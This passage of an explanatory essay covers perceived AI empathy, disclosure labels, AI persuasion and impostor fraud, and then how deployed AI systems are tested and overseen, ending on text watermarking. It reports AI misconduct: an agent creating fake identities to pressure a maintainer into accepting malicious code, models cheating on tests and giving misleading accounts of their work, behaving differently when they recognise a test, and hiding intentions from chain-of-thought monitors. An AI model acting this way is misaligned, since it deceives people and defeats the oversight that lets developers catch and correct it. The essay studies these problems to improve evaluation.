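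In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, presenting AI-generated empathic responses as coming from either a human or an AI. People found the responses more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from responses that expressed shared feeling and care, and it persisted across different models, lengths and delays.

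Rubin and colleagues report that some participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI. These participants also felt less empathy and support, so suspicion alone can reduce the value of a message. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

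This preference reflects more than the quality of the writing. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such experiments, reports that people rate AI-written responses as more empathic than human ones, but lower their ratings when they believe the text came from an AI.

People also lose trust in someone who admits using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the work or that AI had only proofread it. It fell more when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user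 disclosed it.

In a follow-up study of the reasons, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading wheel. Trust in him averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it.

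The difference is 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d, not the d' used earlier for a judge's sensitivity), so a random person from the group without the disclosure would trust the director more than a random person from the other group about 63 per cent of the time. With so few participants, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87. Those who saw the disclosure also thought the director was less committed and less authentic, and that his way of working was less typical.

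The experiment compares people who learned that the director used ChatGPT with people who saw a loading wheel and had no particular reason to think of AI. This doesn't establish that honesty lowers trust, because the experiment didn't test how people respond when a director hides his use of ChatGPT and is found out. The earlier experiments suggest that they would trust him less than a director who was honest about it. The lower trust may also be reasonable, since someone who hands a dismissal letter to a chatbot may be taking less care.

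Other recent experiments mostly find a penalty too. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. In 14 of them, believing that AI was involved significantly lowered evaluations. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages that people wrote with AI assistance and for messages that AI wrote alone. But people may judge the writer more harshly rather than the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted the quality of the text equally with either label, but thought the supposed AI user was less qualified and less hard-working.

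Disclosing the use of AI does not always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some ways of disclosing AI use in news articles lowered readers' trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner stating that a chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it, with all effects below 0.08 standard deviations. Many participants had probably already assumed it was an AI. Banners warning that the chatbot tended to flatter users lowered trust in it slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on whether people followed its advice.

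### Do labels make trust better calibrated?

A label that lowers trust is useful only if it lowers trust in misleading content. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write accurate and misleading social media posts about health, based on rumours that experts had already checked. Participants rated eight posts, half of them accurate, with or without a red notice saying the content had been detected as AI-generated. With the notice, people believed the accurate posts less and the misleading ones more.

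Some people may take an AI label as a sign of authority. The Debrief gives the example of X users who ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, to check posts and treat its replies as authoritative. In a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Grok 3 gave wrong answers to 94 per cent of questions about identifying news articles. Identifying an article is a different task from checking a claim, and newer models may do better, so the test doesn't measure how often those users were misled.

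The effect of a label also depends on its context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. When only some items carry a credibility warning, people also find the others more believable. A website that labels the machine-written posts it detects may therefore make those it misses seem more credible.

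Most of the internet is now a mixture of human and machine writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) makes this point about Amazon, where readers can suspect any book whose origin they can't verify, including one that a person spent years writing.

### Machines taken for people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that machines can be more persuasive than people. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and elsewhere published it in June 2026, reporting four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first two, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved participants' views,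 compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

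The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A machine passing for a person has to type at a human pace, as the machines in San Diego did, so it would lose the advantage of speed. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and its operator could run thousands of copies. The experiments compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much of the persuasion depended on what people believed about their partner. But labelling the AI might not have protected them. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans read AI-generated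 policy messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or unlabelled. The labels made little difference to how persuasive the messages were.

Fraud is a clearer harm than persuasion, which is not harmful in itself, especially if the arguments are sound. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Americans reported losing about $2.95 billion in 2024 to impostor scams, in which someone pretends to be a bank, a government office or a relative. That figure includes scams carried out with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to the losses.

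The best-known cases involve criminals who use AI to look or sound like someone else. In Hong Kong in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. The employee needed to know who was behind the call. Proof that it was a human would not have helped, because the criminals were human.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when the institute was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had internet access, and some of their safety filters were switched off. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, it created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the change.

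The fake identities exploited the fact that several people vouching for a change are better evidence than one, unless they are all the same agent. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and careful review was enough here because the maintainer could examine the code itself, whoever had sent it. A person who gets a message from a stranger who claims to be in trouble often has nothing like that to examine.

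AISI found some unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 test runs and no evidence of actual harm. It advises caution in interpreting the incident, partly because a mistake in the set-up meant the agent was sometimes told that the task had no legitimate solution. The agent also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake, however, and AISI can't yet say how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The incident shows that an agent can take such actions, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

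### When people dismiss what is real

The opposite mistake is to take a real person or a genuine recording for a fake. Interrogators in Turing tests have mistaken people for machines, and AI detectors have wrongly flagged honest students. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' study felt less comforted when they suspected AI, which shows that a sincere writer's message could give less comfort even if nobody openly accuses the writer of using AI. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, worries in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere if people come to assume they are all AI-generated, though this is a prediction rather than a finding.

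Dishonest people can benefit from doubts about who is speaking, because a true recording becomes easier to deny as the public learns that convincing fakes exist. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape gains little by calling the recording fake if viewers think that 1 in 100 damaging recordings is fake, but the same denial is quite plausible if they think that 40 in 100 are.

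People have already tried to discredit recordings and photographs by claiming that AI may have made them. In 2023, lawyers for Tesla argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system might be deepfakes, and in 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. The judge in the Tesla case rejected the argument, and photographs taken by many other people at the rally contradicted Trump's claim.

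The best experimental evidence comes from Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who didn't respond. The tactic mostly failed when participants saw a video of the politician's remarks.

The limit for video may not last. The researchers published these results in 2024, before convincing AI video was widely available, and viewers who have since seen many good fakes may be more willing to doubt a real one. Independent evidence should remain more persuasive, because dozens of recordings from different phones, along with witnesses who can be questioned, are much harder to deny than a single clip.

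Some extra doubt is justified where fakes are common, because trust in recordings should fall as they become less reliable. But general suspicion, like that of the cynical judge in the earlier example, doesn't make anyone better at telling true from false.

### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought these harms justified drastic action. In his 2023 essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, he compared AI systems that pass as human to forged banknotes. A forged note cheats whoever accepts it, and if enough of them circulate, people stop trusting genuine notes too. Dennett argued that we find it almost impossible not to treat something that talks sensibly as a person. Powerful companies and governments could use that tendency to manipulate us, and democracy depends on citizens who can inform themselves and trust one another. He wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit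 people or passing them on, and technical marks that would reveal them, like the patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

The best reply is that people want many humanlike systems and benefit from them. Unlike a forged banknote, which is useful only for cheating, a chatbot with a human manner can help a learner practise a language, play a patient for a medical student, or keep someone company at night when their friends are asleep. Someone who has lost their voice to illness may want a synthetic one that sounds like their own. The experiments described earlier also needed machines that could pass as human.

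This reply succeeds against a ban on humanlike systems, but Dennett mainly objected to passing them off as people. The language learner and the medical student know they are talking to a machine, and participants in a Turing test have agreed to be fooled. The person with the synthetic voice isn't a counterfeit, because the words are theirs.

Cases are hard when the benefit depends on the deception. Since people feel more supported by a message they believe is human, a support service might comfort its clients more by hiding its chatbot. But those clients would be relying on a false belief that somebody cared, and would probably trust the service much less if they found out. The practice would also give everyone else more reason to doubt messages from real people, much as forged banknotes make people doubt genuine ones. This wider harm is the strongest part of Dennett's argument.

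His remedy is less convincing as a protection against manipulation. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine would keep them from mistaking it for a person, but the label experiments suggest that the machine would often influence them just as much. For example, a lender's chatbot that says it is an AI can still fail to mention the cheaper mortgage.

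## What does the difficulty mean for testing and overseeing deployed systems?

Labeling a mortgage chatbot as a machine doesn't show customers how often its advice is wrong. Someone has to test the chatbot to find that out. The exam that human advisers take is an obvious test, but a pass is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person.

### From the exam to the job

A licensing exam for doctors tests a small part of the job. It may not test whether a candidate notices that a patient is too embarrassed to mention a symptom, or whether the candidate asks for help with an unfamiliar problem. Examiners can leave these skills out because people who know enough medicine to pass have usually also learned them from years on hospital wards and from ordinary life.

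This link between tested and untested skills holds for people, but it may not hold for a language model, which can learn to answer the questions from text alone and may lack skills that nearly every doctor has. Someone therefore has to check whether systems that do well in the exam also do well in the job.

In a 2025 experiment, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what care to seek. Language models given the full description named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people who looked for answers as they usually would. Users often left out details the model needed, and sometimes they didn't take up a correct suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, but an exam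 that gives the model all the facts can't show whether they do. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) likewise objects that formal medical tests omit the vague, unstructured questions people ask in daily life.

High scores may also be partly due to a model having seen the same or similar questions in training. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7 per cent of published multiple-choice questions on skin disease. It scored 77.1 per cent on open questions based on case reports that appeared after its training data ended. Writing an answer is harder than choosing one, so the drop doesn't measure how much familiarity helped.

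Simulated patients make a test more like the job. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts conducted simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures of clinical competence, the best specialised medical model scored on average 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts, although some models expressed more empathy than the experts. But Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict the difficulties real users had. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the more direct approach, a trial that randomly assigns some clinicians or hospitals to use a model and compares the results. Researchers must still choose which results to compare. Deaths matter more than correct diagnoses, but so many other things affect deaths that the model's effect is hard to isolate.

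### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a company runs n independent tests of its chatbot and finds no failures. If the chatbot fails in a share p of uses, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

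p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At any higher rate, that many tests would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. A chatbot with a million uses a day could therefore pass all 3,000 tests and still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

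The tests also have to be independent. If the company wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one 300 times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a scenario alike, the company has in effect run ten tests. Ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

No finite set of observations can show for certain how a system will respond to an untried input, so the 3/n limit relies on two assumptions. One is that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of customers write in a mixture of two languages, the tests include no such messages, and the chatbot mishandles a tenth of them. The chatbot will then fail in 1 in 1,000 uses, however many tests the company runs.

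The other assumption is that the system behaves the same way during tests as in use. This can fail even for simple machines. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced the engine's pollution while the test lasted. Engineers designed that software to do so, but a language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

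The damage to the 3/n limit depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a share r of them and always behaves well in those, while treating the others like real use. Only n(1 − r) tests are then informative, so the limit becomes

3 / [n(1 − r)].

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 tests as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, or 10,000 failures a day. If it recognises all of them, passing every test sets no limit on that rate.

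### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises, as shown in its words or its internal activity, that someone is probably testing it. To measure this ability, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best AUROC as 0.83, which means that, given one test transcript and one real one, that model would pick out the test 83 per cent of the time. For agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools, the figure reached 0.95.

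Li and colleagues tried 12 models on 746 transcripts, many from newer tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. The researchers asked the question outright and chose the wording that worked best for each model, so the scores are probably higher than a model would achieve unprompted during a task. They could also be too low if a model concealed what it recognised, which nobody has checked. The examples of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

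A model's awareness of being tested can grow even when developers aren't training it on safety tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published results from an experimental training run in the development of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the model's reasoning mentioned such a test 2 per cent of the time at the start of the run and 20.6 per cent by the end. In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported that the model never mentioned alignment tests when taking tests of ability, so it wasn't mentioning them in every kind of test. The figures come from one run, but OpenAI has also seen later models reason more about graders and oversight during training.

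The newest evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, covers test conversations in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test affected what Mythos did. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected this awareness to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much.

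A model can also behave worse because it recognises a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings in a safety test with their responses in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, but also in 5 to 23 per cent of real ones.

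The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions, and so presumably mistook the warning for a trick, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised their success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The tests only approximately matched the real work, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

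Other models do react when a prompt mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34, while the previous version's share hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes an Indian experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

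These results suggest that the gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves outside them varies in size, and even in direction, with the model and the task. Developers therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from test scores and have to measure it each time. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track it.

### What counts as a success?

Even a score from a system that behaves consistently needs interpretation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR bases this estimate on over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

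In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR (2026) gave three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) |
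|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the model will do a job as instructed, but it could underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success could overestimate the model's ability, because it may be unable to do the task when there is no loophole. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the range became extremely wide.

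METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on evidence from outside the test, namely the long-term trend and scores on other tests, to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

The problem is much smaller for models that rarely cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that in independent tests by the company Gray Swan, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a low rate can mean either that a model has stopped cheating or that it recognises the situations testers set up to catch it. METR said of Sol that it would worry more about future models if they showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it makes good results hard for testers to believe, so they need evidence other than behaviour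 to tell the two explanations apart.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Most leading models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. It can reveal that a model reached a correct answer by cheating, or behaved well because it thought someone was watching. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, partly because OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought. If training penalised a model for writing down a bad intention, the model could learn to omit it and still act on it.

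Developers have sometimes broken this rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that graded some of OpenAI's training runs could see the chains of thought, and Anthropic has made similar mistakes.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave a further reason for confidence, since a model that can't control what it writes while reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there. In September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better at controlling its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks.

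These findings show what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI also found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But reviewers rely on innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that a model is innocent, and it is weaker evidence when the model can hide its intentions. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can repeat internal processing without writing anything down, and they feared that other companies would take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

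An earlier result from o3 shows how hard it can be to interpret a model's silence about its graders. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, a version from near the end of the training run described above reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9 per cent of trials, while the released model did so in 2.7 per cent. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the two versions. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop mentioning the graders.

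### Reading internal activity

Researchers can try to settle such questions by examining the network's internal activity. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 says the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from the model's internal activity that it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Someone who saw only the actions might have attributed them to ignorance of the rules, which would call for a different remedy.

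This conclusion depends on interpreting the internal patterns correctly. Researchers typically identify a pattern by when it appears, and one that appears during forbidden actions might represent risk, or the likelihood that the user will object. Its presence also doesn't show that it influenced what the model did. To test that, researchers can strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which doing this to patterns linked to test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. But outsiders can't run such experiments on the leading commercial models without access that the companies seldom give.

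### Monitoring and outside evaluators

Monitoring a system in use avoids the worry that tests don't resemble real use, although a model may still behave differently when there are signs that it is being monitored. OpenAI automatically monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools. But monitors also make errors. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times in a million uses, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other uses. The monitor will raise about 1,800 alarms, of which 800 are real, and miss 200 failures. Someone has to investigate the alarms, and the missed failures will stay unknown unless another check finds them.

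OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that the company also uses models to search for failures in other models. Such a search can show that a failure exists, but one that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate, because the searching model isn't sampling ordinary use.

Another weakness is that companies have an interest in the results of their own tests. Outside evaluators help with this, but they may be only partly independent. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

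In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that one of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give them the same access as employees.

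Outside estimates are useful even when they aren't conclusive, because readers can compare them with the company's own. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic couldn't confidently say that Mythos 5.2 fell below its threshold for speeding up research. Without METR's estimate, he would have had little to compare with the company's judgement.

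### People who approve machine work

Many organisations rely on a person to approve what a machine produces. This works well if the person can check the output, but people often use machines for tasks they can't fully check.

Chanda and colleagues gave 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an AI assistant's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

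The citations strongly affected whether the physicians believed the assistant. When the assistant was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician abandoned that answer in only 2 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the assistant, but in 15 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But checking the sources, as a careful reviewer should, sometimes led the physicians away from the right answer.

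The published counts also imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. A physician who accepted every answer would have done better on these questions than the physicians who used their judgement. That isn't a good reason to remove the physician, because exam questions don't involve a real patient, and some wrong answers do more harm than others. But the result does show that adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically make a system more accurate. An organisation should measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce, for instance by mixing cases with known answers into their work.

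A machine's account of its own work can mislead reviewers too. When peralice tested Fable 5.2, the automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded so honest that peralice suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, the descriptions didn't match the code. A reviewer with time to read only the descriptions would have believed them.

Another weakness of approving each step separately is that every step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem from experience with a model that works for hours or days. An assistant tidying a shared drive, for example, might ask permission to delete one duplicate file after another until no copy is left. The reviewer needs to see where the sequence is heading, but someone who must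 approve hundreds of steps has little time to work that out.

### Models that grade other models

No company has enough people to read millions of conversations, so developers use models as graders. They usually give the grader a transcript and a list of criteria and ask for a score. The grader doesn't get tired and makes large-scale testing possible. But someone has to check its verdicts too, and its stated reasons may not help much. When GPT-5 judged whether a person or a machine had written a text, its explanations were often wrong.

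One worry is favouritism, and Anthropic tested whether its models give transcripts higher marks when told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b*, a summary of the results, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, while the bias of the newer Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Developers can reduce this bias further by hiding the author's name.

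A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model will miss them even if the model's name is hidden. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If they miss faults independently, 1 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the faults that the first one misses, 5 per cent get past both. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a second model from another company may add less protection than expected. People can estimate what the grader misses by checking a random sample of its verdicts, including cases where it found nothing wrong, provided they can recognise the faults themselves.

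### Safety cases and staged release

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so someone has to judge whether the evidence as a whole justifies using the system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and some AI developers have adopted the idea.

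Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft letters to patients, and a doctor will read each draft before it is sent. The hospital might claim that no more than 1 letter in 10,000 will contain a dangerous error. It could support this with evidence that 1 draft in 1,000 contains such an error and that doctors catch 90 per cent of them. But it also needs evidence that the model drafts real letters as well as it drafted the test letters, and that busy doctors catch errors as often as they did in the trial. If either assumption is false, the test results don't support the claim, even if they were accurate.

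Li and colleagues argue that, because of evaluation awareness, a safety case built on tests that models easily recognise must also allow for models behaving differently in use. The developer could show that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or could rely on safeguards that work even if its behaviour changes. The safety case also has to change when new evidence arrives. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

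Staged release provides some of the missing evidence through real use. A developer first gives access to a small group, watches closely, and expands access only if the results are good. When limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Developers can also proceed in stages before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while smaller runs provided more evidence about how the model would behave.

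A limited release can reveal rare failures that testing is likely to miss. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 3 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 tests, but a 95 per cent chance in a limited release with 300,000 uses. If monitoring detects only half of such failures, the chance of detecting at least one during the release falls to 78 per cent.

These figures assume that the early users resemble the later ones, but a company's own engineers may ask for quite different things than the public does. Staged release also works only if the developer can tolerate the failures it is waiting to observe. A badly worded letter is usually tolerable because the hospital can correct it. When a single failure could do severe and irreversible harm, the developer can't wait for one and has to rely on evidence from before release and on limits to what the system can do.

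## Can marks and credentials prove what behaviour cannot?

A hospital can test its letter-writing model thoroughly and still not know, a year later, which letters in its files the model drafted. The wording won't reliably show it, so the hospital has to record each letter's origin when it is written. Some AI developers, camera makers and identity companies now add similar evidence of origin at the source on a large scale, whereas a detector has to look for traces that a machine happens to leave.

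A text detector that doesn't rely on a watermark can mistake a person's writing for a machine's if the styles are similar, so its false positive rate depends on who is writing. A text watermark is a statistical pattern generated from a secret random key. Human writers can't know the pattern, whatever their style, so one can calculate how often their text will match it by chance.

### Counting green tokens

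Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple design. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The watermark works as follows:

1. Before each token, software combines the previous token with the secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to divide the model's vocabulary at random into favoured ("green") tokens and other ("red") ones. The same key and previous token always give the same division.
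3. It raises the score of every green token slightly, and the model then picks its next token as usual.
4. Later, a checker with the key repeats the division at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

In one of their experiments, the third step multiplied the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If green tokens would have come up half the time without the watermark, they come up 88 per cent of the time with it. But suppose the last word was "Barack" and the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99 per cent. Even if "Obama" is red, the model will write it at least 93 per cent of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices where several tokens would fit.

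The checker turns its count into a score,

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens checked, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what someone without the key would write on average. The bottom line is the standard deviation of that number.

If half the vocabulary is green, a human writer would use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token passage, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the checker counts 130, then z = 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. About one human passage in 90,000 would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which gives about 3 false positives in 100,000, and detected 98.4 per cent of 200-token passages from a small model.

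The actual false positive rate may be higher than this. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the z-score is only an approximation for this design and produces more false positives in practice than the formula predicts. Repetition can also distort the result. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name forty times gets forty green tokens, so the checker should count each repeated pair only once.

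Short passages give weak evidence. A 50-token passage with the same 65 per cent share of green tokens scores only 2.1, and about one human passage in 60 would score at least that high.

Editing also weakens the evidence. In that experiment, about 80 per cent of the tokens in watermarked passages were green. The table shows what to expect if a person replaces the last part of such a passage with their own words, about half of which will be green by chance.

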